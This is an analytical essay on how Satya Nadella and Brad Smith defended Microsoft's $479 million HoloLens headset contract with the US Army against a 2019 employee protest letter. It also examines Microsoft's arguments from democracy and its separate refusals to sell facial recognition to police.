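# How Satya Nadella and Brad Smith answered the 2019 employee letter against Microsoft's HoloLens contract with the US Army

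## The policy Microsoft set before the letter, October to December 2018

On 22 February 2019, a group of Microsoft employees published an open letter demanding that the company cancel a $479 million contract to build headsets for the US Army. They wrote that they refused "to create technology for warfare and oppression" (The Washington Times, 2019). Microsoft kept the contract and defended the decision with a policy it had announced four months earlier, before it won the contract.

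The February letter was addressed to Satya Nadella, who had been chief executive since 2014, and Brad Smith, the president and chief legal officer. Smith handled the company's public arguments about law and government. His profile at CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists privacy, artificial intelligence, human rights and immigration among his subjects. He wrote the policy and did most of the talking about it in 2018.

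The Army's headset began as HoloLens, a Microsoft augmented reality product that overlays computer images on the wearer's view of the real world. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft wins US$480M contract to provide U.S. army with augmented reality prototypes* (2018), Microsoft had sold only about 50,000 by the spring of 2018. The US Army and the Israeli military already used some in training.

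### Google's retreat and Microsoft's own protests

The dispute Smith was answering had started at Google. In September 2017 Google signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The programme could improve the targeting of drone strikes, as Castelino noted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against it and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). That month Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that breaks international norms.

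Google then dropped out of the competition for a far larger contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), on 8 October 2018, four days before the deadline. JEDI would move the Pentagon's data into a commercial cloud and pay a single winner as much as $10 billion. Fortune (2018) reported that Google wanted the Pentagon to split the work among several suppliers and was unsure that the contract would fit its new principles. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, a Google spokesperson also said that the company lacked the necessary security clearances. The missing clearances and the objection to a single supplier were ordinary business reasons to leave, so JEDI is weaker evidence than Maven for the power of staff protest.

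Employee protest at Microsoft had so far changed nothing. In June 2018 employees wrote to Nadella about a $19.4 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), while the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border. Their three demands, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*, were to cancel the contract, adopt a public policy against clients who violate international human rights law, and open the company's government contracts to review. Nadella answered within hours, when more than 100 people had signed, but Microsoft kept the contract. *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* (Bach, 2018) reports that he called the separation policy "abhorrent" and said Microsoft supplied the agency only with email, calendar, messaging and document management. In January Microsoft had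 advertised facial recognition to the same agency as a benefit of its cloud.

Nadella's defence there had rested on how dull the product was, and JEDI was harder to defend that way. On 12 October, hours after the bids closed, anonymous writers calling themselves "Employees of Microsoft" published a letter urging the company not to take part. They quoted a Pentagon official who had said that JEDI "is truly about increasing the lethality of our department", and they complained that the contract's secrecy made it "nearly impossible to know what we as workers would be building". They did not say how many people had signed, and FedScoop's *'Don't bid on JEDI,' employees tell Microsoft* (2018) found nothing to confirm that Microsoft staff had written the letter. Microsoft replied that it could not verify the letter either, that it always encouraged employees to share their views, and that it had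 submitted its bid that day.

### Smith's case for supplying the military

Nadella and Smith discussed the matter with employees at the company's monthly question session on 25 October. The next day, Smith published their position in a Microsoft blog post, *Technology and the US military*.

The October post sets out three convictions. Microsoft believes in a strong national defence and wants the people who provide it to have the country's best technology, including its own. It accepts that AI in weapons and warfare raises new ethical problems, and wants to address them "through the country's civic and democratic processes". It also expects some staff to disagree, and offers to help them find other work inside the company.

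Smith argues for the first of these mostly from history and gratitude. Microsoft had supplied the Defense Department for four decades, and its products ran on bases, ships and aircraft. The company had prospered in the United States, and everyone who lives there depends on its defence. Smith grants that the military's record has blemishes, and sets against them the Civil War, the liberation of Western Europe and relief work after hurricanes and floods. This is a respectable case for equipping an army in general, but it gives little help in judging a particular weapon or war, and Smith names no technology that Microsoft would decline to sell. Google's principles did list applications it would not pursue, though with a loophole that allowed harmful AI where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".

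Smith bases his argument about the ethics of AI in war on civilian control. The executive branch, Congress and the courts govern the US military, which has already had to deal with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and he says public law has proved vital each time. He concludes that the institutions that made those laws should also make the rules for AI, and that a technology company should supply the military while pressing those institutions for good laws. The JEDI letter had already pointed out the difficulty that this civilian authority would be the Trump administration. Civilian control settles who answers for a decision to use force, but the post hardly addresses whether a private company should supply the technology for it.

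Smith ends with his main argument against the protesters, that to leave the market "is to reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" about the responsible use of new technology. On this view, nobody can expect wise rules if the people who understand the technology best leave the debate. He repeated the point soon afterwards at the Web Summit in Lisbon, telling Versano and Heath (2018) that Microsoft thought it would be more persuasive if it stayed engaged.

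In the October post, Smith promises that Microsoft will try to influence law and policy, but he claims no control over how the military would use a product after delivery and attaches no conditions to a sale. An engineer who feared that her work would help kill people could learn from the post that Microsoft would lobby for good rules, but not that it could limit how the military used the product.

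Even the smaller claim is incomplete, because Smith treats leaving the market as leaving the conversation. Many people argue about military AI without selling any, and Google's exit from Maven, with the principles that followed, was a prominent contribution to the debate. In Lisbon Smith pointed out that Microsoft had sued the government several times over surveillance and immigration. Those suits show that a supplier can sue its customer and keep the account, but not that Microsoft needed defence contracts in order to sue. Smith probably meant that a firm that runs the government's systems has access to officials and knows better than outsiders what those systems do. This is plausible, but he cites no case in which a military contract had enabled Microsoft to get military policy changed.

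Influence over a buyer also depends on what the buyer stands to lose. By promising that Microsoft would never withdraw, Smith had given up his strongest leverage, the threat to do so. The Pentagon also had other potential suppliers. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that most commercial AI firms appear willing to work with the Pentagon, even if coverage of Maven may have suggested otherwise.

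Later bargaining over military AI only weakly supports the claim of influence. Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that by May 2026 Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to let the military use their AI in classified systems for "any lawful purpose", or on similar terms. The AI company Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. The terms varied somewhat among the companies that agreed. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's had none. A supplier can apparently win some concessions when it signs a contract, but they fall far short of shaping how an army fights.

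### The Army contract

Microsoft won JEDI, the contract that Smith was defending in October, a year later, as Harney reported in *Microsoft Wins $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract, Beating Amazon* (2019). The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021 after long delays, saying that it "no longer meets the requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2021). The policy outlasted the contract because Microsoft had meanwhile won a quite different one.

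The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, is the Army's programme for a headset that soldiers wear in combat. Smith does not mention it in the October post, and refers to augmented reality only once, alongside AI, as a technology that raises "new and profoundly important issues". The Army had already opened the tender in August and met 25 interested companies early that month. It approved the programme on 25 September, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Employees who read the post a month later could learn Microsoft's general position from it, but not that the Army was about to choose a maker of combat headsets or that Microsoft hoped to be chosen.

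BloombergQuint's *Microsoft Will Keep Pursuing Military Deals Amid Employee Concerns* quoted Smith as writing that Microsoft had readily decided to pursue "these projects", while the text on Microsoft's site now reads "this project", which can only mean JEDI. Smith may have had more than one contract in mind, but the difference in wording is too small to draw a conclusion from.

The Army awarded the contract on 28 November under an "other transaction agreement" worth up to $479.1 million (McDaniel, 2018), which most newspapers rounded to $480 million. The Army had designed the bidding to attract companies from outside the traditional defence industry, and Magic Leap, the main rival to HoloLens, had also competed. Microsoft had two years to deliver up to 2,550 prototypes in four batches, each closer to a finished military product. The first batch, which DOT&E dates to March 2019, was 50 commercial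 HoloLens 2 headsets with a thermal sensor, military software and maps. If the prototypes worked, the Army might buy more than 100,000 headsets. It later planned for 121,500, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022).

The Army openly said it wanted the headsets to make soldiers more lethal. The tender, as Auganix (2018) quoted it, asked for ways to "accelerate lethal defensive and offensive capabilities". The government's description of the programme said the aim was to "increase lethality by enhancing the ability to detect, decide and engage" before an enemy could. A year later DOT&E still referred to the "stated program goal of increased lethality", and recommended that the Army measure it by sending platoons with and without the headset against a strong opposing force.

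*Microsoft Wins $480 Million Augmented Reality Army Contract Amid Employee Protests* (Fleishman, 2018) lists technical requirements including machine learning to identify objects and targets, and software to suggest routes, spot tripwires and warn of GPS jamming. Ideally, the headset would detect a human-sized object 150 metres away with 90 per cent accuracy by starlight alone. All the equipment, including any pack worn on the body, should weigh no more than four pounds.

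The Army wanted the headset not only to help soldiers kill but also to protect their hearing, watch for concussion and monitor their vital signs. Soldiers would use it in training as well as combat. The DoD Inspector General lists lethality as one of seven requirements, along with protection, survivability and mobility. A defender of the contract could fairly say that equipment that helps soldiers see in the dark also helps them survive. Microsoft's spokesman described the technology in mild terms, saying it would give troops "more and better information to make decisions". He also said that the work took the company's relationship with the Defense Department into a "new area".

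That last remark is hard to reconcile with the October argument, which relied heavily on forty years of similar work. Smith's first conviction certainly covers IVAS, since he promised the best technology and made no exception for weapons. His supporting reasons fit it less well. A cloud service has many uses, most of them clerical, and its maker can honestly say it does not know what the customer will do with it. But the Army had written the use of IVAS into the specification, so Microsoft knew it was helping soldiers aim, even though it would not choose their targets.

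Smith gave no sign of seeing a difference. In October he had promised the armed forces the best technology Microsoft made. On 1 December, three days after the award, he joined a panel at the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California, an annual gathering of defence officials and contractors. There he repeated the phrase, then widened it to "all the technology we create. Full stop." He acknowledged "some angst" in the workforce, Microsoft's included, and recalled an email from an employee who had grown up in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999, and who needed to think through the company's reasons for military work. Smith said he understood the hesitation, but he mentioned no resulting action or change of policy, as the Los Angeles Times observed in *Microsoft will give the U.S. military access to 'all the technology'* (2018). He wanted Silicon Valley to know "how ethical and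 honorable a tradition the military has".

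## The letter, the refusal to cancel and the offer of other work, February 2019

On Friday 22 February 2019, twelve weeks after Smith praised the military in Simi Valley, Microsoft employees began sharing the February letter on the company's discussion boards and by email. Truthdig's *Microsoft Workers Demand End to Army Contract in Powerful Letter* reported that a group called Microsoft Workers 4 Good released it on Twitter the same day, with a link where colleagues could add their names. According to The Register's *Microsoft 'welcomes dialog' over HoloLens use by the military* (2019), the group had first appeared at the end of January, when it focused on the activities of the political action committee through which Microsoft gives money to politicians.

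Nadella was due to present the HoloLens 2 in Barcelona that Sunday, so reporters were already writing about the headset when they learned of the protest. The organisers did not give their names. One who had helped draft the letter feared retribution, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft workers call for end to Pentagon contract*. Three employees described the campaign in *Microsoft workers demand it drop $480 million U.S. Army contract* (Dave, 2019). One said that several organisers worked in cloud computing, and another said it was unclear whether any of the leading petitioners had worked on the Army contract.

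### The three demands

The employees wanted Microsoft to cancel the IVAS contract, stop developing "any and all weapons technologies" and publish an acceptable use policy committing it to this. They also asked for an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce the policy and publicly confirm that the company was complying. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Demand Company End $480 Million Contract With US Army* printed the letter in full.

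The employees based their case for all three on Microsoft's history. The company had licensed technology to the military before, they wrote, but "it has never crossed the line into weapons development. With this contract, it does." As evidence they cited the statement of purpose in which the Army promised "increased lethality", and nobody at Microsoft disputed that wording. The tender supports their claim in more detail. The South China Morning Post reported that the Army wanted a headset that would automatically recognise and target "relevant threats" and let soldiers see where their weapon was pointing without a laser that could reveal their position. Unlike an email server, such a headset would be used directly in shooting.

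The headset doesn't fire anything, though, and whether it counts as a weapon depends on a definition that the employees never gave. Anyone applying a ban on all weapons technologies would have to decide whether it covered night-vision goggles, a training simulator or the JEDI cloud. Near the end of the letter, the employees used a different standard, asking Microsoft to stop adding to the Army's "ability to cause harm and violence". Read strictly, that could include Windows on a base's computers. A protester described the objection more narrowly to PCMag, in a report that MacSurfer carried, saying that the employees objected to making tools that hurt people and that colleagues could agree whether or not they supported the military.

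The employees also claimed that IVAS would turn war into a "video game" and distance soldiers from bloodshed. Headline writers liked this claim, but it is the weakest part of the letter. The employees cited no evidence for it, and a soldier wearing the headset would be on the battlefield, seeing the real scene with graphics laid over it. The worry applies more to a drone operator watching a screen far from the fighting than to an infantryman.

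The employees also complained that AETHER, Microsoft's internal review board for AI ethics, was "opaque to Microsoft workers, and clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development". Gizmodo reported that top executives sat on the board and that most employees apparently did not know the tenets it applied. Microsoft declined to comment on how the board worked. The existence of the IVAS contract does not quite prove, as the employees thought, that the board was too weak. AETHER may never have reviewed the contract, or may have reviewed it and found nothing wrong, since company policy allowed military sales without exception. Neither outsiders nor, apparently, most of the staff could tell which had happened, and this is better evidence that the board was opaque than that it was weak.

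To show that Microsoft could hold itself to a standard, the employees pointed to its accessibility and security guidelines, which they said went "above and beyond", and asked for "the same approach" to ethics. The comparison makes their case look a little stronger than it was, because Microsoft can make almost any product accessible and still sell it to the same customer, whereas the policy they wanted would have meant losing the Army contract and any larger order that followed.

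### How many signed

The number of signatures rose quickly over the first weekend. More than 50 people had signed when BuzzFeed News published *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* on Friday 22 February. Dave reported 94 signatures that day, and the group claimed more than 100 by the end of it. CNN (2019) still reported more than 100 on Monday 25 February, a figure organisers had given it the week before. By then the organisers were telling Gizmodo that they had more than 250.

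Microsoft employed about 130,000 people, so 50 signatures amounted to 0.04 per cent of its staff, 100 to 0.08 per cent, and 250 to 0.19 per cent, or roughly one employee in 520. All the totals seem to have come from the organisers. The Google letter against Project Maven had drawn roughly sixteen times as many names as the highest total. The Register compared Microsoft's total with the 806 Britons who had signed a petition called "Justice for cats".

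The letter therefore does not show whether Microsoft's workforce supported or opposed the contract. Few employees signed it, but most people in a large company never sign anything against their employer, and at least one of the organisers thought signing was risky. The share of HoloLens engineers who signed would be more useful, but nobody published it.

### What the company answered

Microsoft first replied with one sentence to BuzzFeed News, saying it appreciated feedback. O'Brien (2019) noted in *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* that the company had not addressed the specific demands and had instead pointed to the October post. A spokesperson then gave a five-sentence statement, which Gizmodo printed.

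Microsoft's response opens with the claim that the company "gave this issue careful consideration" and had set out its view in October. That is true if "this issue" means military work in general, but the employees' complaint was narrower, and Smith's October post never mentioned the headset.

The second sentence repeats the earlier reply that the company appreciates feedback and provides "many avenues" for employees' voices. The employees had asked for "a say in how our work is used", which a company can withhold even if it listens to everyone.

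In the third, the spokesperson adds that Microsoft "heard from many employees throughout the fall". The Army announced the award at the end of November, and according to the organisers the news surprised HoloLens staff. So for most of the autumn, employees could have objected to military work in principle or to JEDI, but hardly to a headset contract the company had not yet won. The spokesperson did not mention what the employees had said or whether it had changed anything.

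The refusal comes in the fourth sentence, where Microsoft says it is committed to supplying the Defense Department, "which includes the U.S. Army under this contract". The words "as we said then" present this as a restatement, and Microsoft had made the general commitment four months earlier. But the mention of the Army contract was new, and it removed any doubt about whether Smith's promise of the company's best technology extended to combat equipment. In the last sentence, Microsoft promises to stay engaged, as a "corporate citizen", in the ethical and policy questions that AI raises for the military. This commits the company to taking part in public debate but doesn't change how it reviews contracts.

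In the statement, Microsoft plainly refuses the first demand. It implicitly refuses half of the second, because it cannot deliver IVAS and also give up all weapons work as the employees understood it. The statement does not address the acceptable use policy or the external board.

*Microsoft, unlike Google, will sell Pentagon artificial intelligence, other advanced technology* (2018) quotes Smith as saying the previous October that Microsoft "can't control how the U.S. military uses our technology" after handing it over. This is a reasonable objection to policing a customer's conduct. It is a weaker objection to an acceptable use policy that covers what the company agrees to build, because Microsoft did not need control over soldiers to decline a tender that asked for lethality.

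The spokesperson did not discuss whether a combat headset differs from general technology, but came closest with the phrase "which includes", presenting IVAS as one more case of supplying the Defense Department. This agrees with Smith's remark in December that the military would get everything Microsoft made, and the company may have believed that the distinction did not matter. There is a decent argument for that view, though Microsoft did not make it that week. Soldiers have always depended on equipment that helps them kill, and anyone who thinks a country should have an army must think that somebody should make that equipment.

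The Army came closer than Microsoft to answering the charge that IVAS would help people kill. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Isaac Taylor, would not comment on a private company's policies, but he told Task & Purpose for its article *'We do not want to become war profiteers'* that keeping an advantage over possible enemies and deterring aggression "is the safest way to preserve peace". Ryan McCarthy, the Army's undersecretary, said he hoped the country's "best and brightest" would want to build systems for the Army. Taylor's reply implies that a more lethal army has to fight less often. That may not apply to a headset, but it gave employees an argument they could dispute, which Microsoft's statement about avenues for feedback did not.

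### The transfer offer

Nadella and Smith had offered to let objectors change jobs before employees wrote the February letter. They made the offer to staff at the question session on 25 October 2018, as The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft to keep working with US military, despite concerns* reported, and Smith put it in writing the next day. Reports of the February dispute often mention the offer, which can give the impression that Microsoft made it in reply to the letter. The spokesperson's statement in February did not mention it.

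In the October post, Microsoft introduces the offer by acknowledging that some employees are citizens of other countries and may not want to work on certain projects. It tells employees who want to join a different project or team, "for whatever reason", that "we support talent mobility". It says it often has open jobs and wants people to look for the work they want, "including with help from Microsoft's HR team".

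Smith's offer committed Microsoft to little. He prefaced it with "as is always the case", so by his own account it described existing practice. Employees had to find a vacancy themselves, and the post did not guarantee that one would exist, that it would come at the same grade and pay, or that they could stop work on the disputed project while looking. A manager could turn down an objector's application without breaking any commitment in the post. The best part of the wording is "for whatever reason", which spares employees from having to justify their moral objections to a personnel officer.

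The February letter quotes a stronger version of Smith's offer, that concerned employees "would be allowed to move to other work within the company", but those words do not appear in his post. The exact words are a reporter's summary of the post in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Wins $480 Million Army Battlefield Contract* (2018), published the day after the award. The protesters probably copied them from there, or from another outlet that ran the story, and mistook the paraphrase for a quotation. A month before that story, BloombergQuint had carried a Bloomberg report that quoted the "talent mobility" sentence correctly.

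Others had overstated the offer too. Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* said in October that the company would work with opposed employees to transfer them. The South China Morning Post wrote that Microsoft would allow people to change positions if their roles "betrayed their values". Microsoft had encouraged employees to look at its vacancies, but these reports described something like a right of conscientious objection, and the company had little reason to correct them. The misquotation doesn't weaken the protesters' argument, since they found even the stronger version inadequate and the actual offer gave them less.

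The employees had two complaints about the offer of other work. First, they said that people cannot decide whether to leave a project if nobody properly tells them what their work is for. The JEDI letter had raised the same problem in October about another, secretive contract. Second, many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing that it would help architects design buildings or teach people surgery and the piano. Moving to another team would not stop the Army from getting what they had already built.

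The complaint about past work is hard to answer, but it is also hard to see what any employer could do about it. Microsoft owns the code, and a product built by hundreds of people could never enter a new market if each of them had a veto. HoloLens staff could also have known that armies were interested, since two armies were already training with the headset. But the employees asked for a published policy rather than a veto, so that engineers could know before starting work which uses the company would allow, and even a permissive policy would achieve that.

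Brad Smith's October 2018 post had already said bluntly that the military could have whatever Microsoft made, so anyone who joined the HoloLens team after reading it had notice. But the breadth of that promise made the offer of a transfer less useful. An engineer who left HoloLens to avoid military work might end up in cloud computing, the division where several of the organisers already worked and which was then competing for the Pentagon's JEDI contract.

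The offer helps an employee who knows she is working on IVAS and wants to stop. She can try to leave the project without resigning, and Microsoft is large enough that she has a fair chance of finding another role. If she objects only to doing the work herself, that may be enough. But the February protesters objected to Microsoft doing the work at all, and a transfer would remove a critic from the team without stopping the project.

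Whether anyone took up the offer because of IVAS is unknown. The reports of that week mention no employee who had moved or tried to, and Microsoft gave no figures. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence either way, because people often change teams in a large company, and an offer open "for whatever reason" would leave no separate record of those who moved because of their principles.

Nobody at Microsoft publicly answered the complaint that engineers lacked the information to choose. Smith was the obvious person to do so, since the employees had addressed the letter to him and disputed his offer in it, but the press that week quoted only his statements from October. CNN, for instance, took its description of the transfer offer from his October post. Nadella defended the contract in Barcelona that Monday, but he didn't mention transfers in the remarks CNN published.

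## Nadella's argument from democracy and the objections to it, 2019

Nadella answered the protesters on 25 February 2019 at Mobile World Congress, the mobile industry's trade show in Barcelona, where he had unveiled the $3,500 HoloLens 2 the day before. He told CNN that Microsoft had made "a principled decision" not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies" to protect people's freedoms. He said the company had been "very transparent" about the decision and would continue its dialogue with employees.

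Nadella was blunter about the protest itself. He said the matter was not one for "arbitrary action by a single company" and was "not about 50 people or 100 people", or even 100,000, but about "being a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy". By this reasoning, even a petition from three-quarters of Microsoft's staff would have made no difference.

Nadella appears to have given no other interview about IVAS that week. GeekWire and Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella responds to Army HoloLens contract backlash* both took his remarks from CNN. His public defence of the contract that week therefore amounts to a few sentences, some of which don't address the complaint very well. Smith had been open about the general policy in October, but had not mentioned the headset. Nadella also said Microsoft was "clear-eyed" about its responsibility for the unintended consequences of technology,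 but the employees were objecting to an intended consequence, since the Army had asked in writing for lethality.

### The argument in steps

Nadella never set out his reasoning in full, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. Citizens of a democracy elect institutions to protect their freedoms.
2. Decisions about the use of force belong to those institutions, because voters can remove the people in charge.
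3. A company that withholds technology because it dislikes the use puts its own judgement in place of theirs, though nobody elected it.
4. A responsible company therefore supplies the technology, however many of its staff object, because they are not the electorate either.

Smith had already made the best case for this view in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), a July post that called for laws on the subject. He wanted elected governments to make the rules for companies, and thought it less sensible "to ask unelected companies to regulate such a government". He also argued, on practical grounds, that one company achieves little by changing its practices if its competitors keep theirs. And he warned against judging a customer by the politics of the moment, since an agency that does something objectionable today may do something laudable tomorrow.

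The argument has appeal because many people who distrust the Pentagon would be even less happy if a few technology executives decided which wars the country could equip itself to fight.

### From "democracies" to "an American company"

In July 2019 Nadella returned to the subject in an interview with Hope King of Cheddar, a financial news channel. Washington Technology's *Microsoft CEO offers defense for military work* reported that the subject took up about two minutes of the 15-minute interview. Nadella said Microsoft would "absolutely" serve the government and its agencies. He said that both the company and the government had ethical principles, and that he trusted the democratic process to keep them "top of mind".

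In Barcelona, Nadella had talked about who has the right to decide. Here he predicted that those people would decide well, which is a riskier claim. A year earlier he had called an elected administration's separation of migrant families "abhorrent", so he knew the process could go wrong. His best reply is that elections, courts and the press correct a government's mistakes over time, and that nothing comparable corrects a company's. That may well be true, but it doesn't help an engineer whose product is in use before the mistake is corrected.

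Microsoft won JEDI that October, and interviewers asked Nadella about the employees who had opposed the bid. He told Quartz that "as an American company" Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions elected "in our democracy". He repeated the phrase "as an American company" at a festival in New York and said employees had been right to push back, according to Pulse 2.0's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Reflects On Pentagon Deal, Community, And Productivity*.

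In February Nadella had spoken of "democracies". The change may not have been deliberate, since he was answering questions about the Pentagon and had already spoken of "our democracy" to Cheddar in July. But it suited how he was describing the world by then. In a new afterword to his book *Hit Refresh*, he wrote that every country would put its own interests first, "as they should". When GeekWire (2019) asked whether this was a capitulation to nationalism, he replied that elections are local and that growth has to reach people where they live.

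Intentionally or not, he gave different reasons in the two versions. If Microsoft supplies armies because voters have chosen the governments that command them, the same reason applies to every democracy, and a citizen of any of them could accept it. It would also commit Microsoft to supplying two democracies in a dispute with each other, and to judging which governments count as democratic. A promise to supply the US Army because Microsoft is an American company is easier to keep. It is also closer to Smith's October post, which expressed gratitude to the people who defend the United States.

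Nadella's narrower version also gives employees outside the United States less reason to support the contract. Microsoft Workers 4 Good described itself as "a global coalition" and complained in the February letter of "helping one country's government" become more lethal. Nadella's argument likewise treats the contract as work for one country. An engineer in Hyderabad who has never voted in an American election is not part of the "we" who elected that country's government, so the argument gives her no reason to do the work except that her employer is based there.

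Nadella's argument also doesn't give Microsoft a rule for foreign armies. The Israeli military already had some HoloLens headsets. The February version of the argument implies that Microsoft should not withhold technology from Israel's elected government, but the autumn version does not apply to Israel. Microsoft faced the question in practice in 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

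### Does respect for elected government require a sale?

Even if elected institutions alone should decide when a country uses force, it doesn't follow that any particular company has to equip them. The Army chose its headset through a competition that no company had to enter, and Google did nothing undemocratic when it stayed out of JEDI. A legislature that wants to compel a company to supply something can try to pass a law. Otherwise, companies in a democracy are free to choose their customers, which is presumably one of the freedoms Nadella wanted the military to protect.

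The claim that a company replaces the government's judgement with its own when it declines a contract is also wrong, or at least exaggerated. The company decides what it will make, but the Army still decides what to buy and how to fight. It could have turned to Microsoft's rival Magic Leap.

Nadella could reply that if every company refused, voters might elect a government that had promised to modernise the army, and nobody would sell it the equipment. The separate refusals would together amount to a veto by people nobody had elected. That is a serious worry when only one or two companies can make a technology, but it was a remote one for IVAS, which had attracted plenty of interested companies.

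Nadella could also stress the word "arbitrary" in his answer and argue that an army needs suppliers that don't come and go with each administration or petition. He told GeekWire that Microsoft had won JEDI by "staying out of politics", and selling to whichever government the voters choose is neutral in a sense. But a published list of things Microsoft will not build would be just as predictable and as neutral between parties. The employees had asked for a policy of that kind in February.

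His dismissal of the number of signatures has a similar gap. Employees cannot outvote the electorate, but they had petitioned their employer, whose executives were not elected either. According to Pulse 2.0, Nadella told an internal meeting that the senior leadership team had agreed to offer its best technology to the institutions that protect American democracy. The decision to supply them was therefore also made by a small, unelected group.

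By the autumn Nadella had a plainer justification. He told GeekWire that leaders should hear all opinions respectfully and ask why people are concerned, but then "you have to make decisions", and 100,000 people will never agree on every issue. He said leaders should be open about their principles with the people who disagree. This is a sensible way to run a company, but it would justify turning the Army down just as well as selling to it, so it doesn't support the argument from democracy.

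### The "democratic excuse"

A day after the CNN interview, the international law blog Opinio Juris published a longer criticism, *Microsoft's Moral Abdication*. The article first objects to the word "withhold". It argues that the Army was paying Microsoft to develop new technology to make soldiers more lethal, so the company was not deciding whether to keep back something it had already made.

This objection is good but slightly overstated. The first headsets were adapted commercial devices, so Microsoft did have something to withhold, but the later batches were to be more specifically military. Smith's July 2018 post also supports the critics. He wrote that a company finds it difficult to regulate what others build with its off-the-shelf technology but can manage its own consultants' work much more tightly, and IVAS was far closer to the consultants' work.

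A defender of Nadella could correctly answer that a company can withhold its skill as well as its goods, and that governments have long paid companies to develop what they need. But developing the equipment also makes Microsoft a partner in its design, which makes it harder to argue that how the equipment is used is not the company's concern.

The article's broader objection is that scientists remain responsible for thinking about how a government will use their work, even when that government is a democracy. It concludes that "even great democracies do terrible things" and cites two scientists as examples. Louis Fieser, according to the article, developed napalm to make flamethrowers more lethal. The military soon used it to bomb whole areas of Japan, killing more people than the atomic bomb did. Robert Oppenheimer calmed doubters at Los Alamos by persuading them that political and military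 questions were for others to settle, and later told President Truman that he had blood on his hands.

These examples are better evidence that scientists come to regret their work than that they should have refused it. Both men were working in the middle of a world war, and a chemist or physicist who refused would have been gambling on its outcome. The article doesn't argue for refusal, though. It expressly declines to compare IVAS with the atomic bomb, and allows that the headset might help soldiers tell combatants from civilians and so reduce suffering. Microsoft might think it over and properly decide to go ahead. But the article finds it unacceptable to use the customer's democratic credentials as a reason not to think it over.

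Nadella could reply that Microsoft had thought the contract over. Its spokesperson had claimed "careful consideration", and although no outsider could check this, the article contains no evidence against it. But he would then be giving up the argument from democracy, because if Microsoft had to weigh the benefits and harms of IVAS before agreeing to build it, an elected government's wish to have it did not settle the matter.

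### The police departments Microsoft turned down

Seven weeks after Barcelona, Smith told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to a law enforcement agency. Claims Journal ran the Reuters report of his remarks as *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019). Officers had wanted to scan the face of anyone they pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Smith said Microsoft told the agency "this technology is not your answer" after concluding that the system, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would too often lead police to hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning.

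Smith didn't name the agency. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* describes what appears to be the same case, a local police department in California that wanted live facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. Microsoft called that use "premature". Smith also told the Stanford audience that the company had refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a non-profit that rates political liberty, classed as not free. Microsoft had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison because it expected it to improve safety in a limited setting.

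The refusal in the foreign capital fits Nadella's principle because the government there was not democratic, but the Californian refusal does not fit it. A police department, like the Army, is unelected but answers to elected officials and exists to protect the public. Microsoft withheld the technology from an arm of democratic government because it judged that the intended use would hurt people.

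One way to reconcile the two decisions is to treat the Californian case as quality control. A supplier that knows its product will make too many mistakes should tell the customer, and no theory of democracy requires it to sell something that doesn't work. This is a fair defence of what Microsoft did in 2019, but it justifies much less of what the company did in 2020.

On 11 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that Microsoft had no such customers at the time, so it lost no existing business by making the promise. Better accuracy alone would not meet Smith's condition.

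Nadella has a better reply here. Microsoft was waiting for Congress, and a company that holds back a product until elected representatives have made rules for it is deferring to them. The military already worked under a large body of law, while few laws governed how police used facial recognition. On this view, selling to the Army and withholding facial recognition from police both leave the final decision to elected institutions.

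But Smith's October post had described AI in weapons as a source of new ethical problems that public law still had to address. If the lack of rules was a reason not to sell facial recognition to the police, it was also a reason not to sell the Army a headset that identifies targets until Congress had addressed the issue. The elected legislature of Washington, Microsoft's home state, had already passed a law on facial recognition in March 2020. It required police to get a warrant except in emergencies, and Smith called it a possible model for the country, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. Microsoft still wouldn't sell the technology to police in the state, because it had decided to wait for a national law.

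None of this made the refusals undemocratic. California also blocked facial recognition on police body cameras, as the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, noted in 2020. Microsoft had used its own judgement to reject a use that the state's elected government later rejected too, and this undermined nobody's authority. The February protesters wanted the company to exercise roughly the same kind of judgement about weapons.

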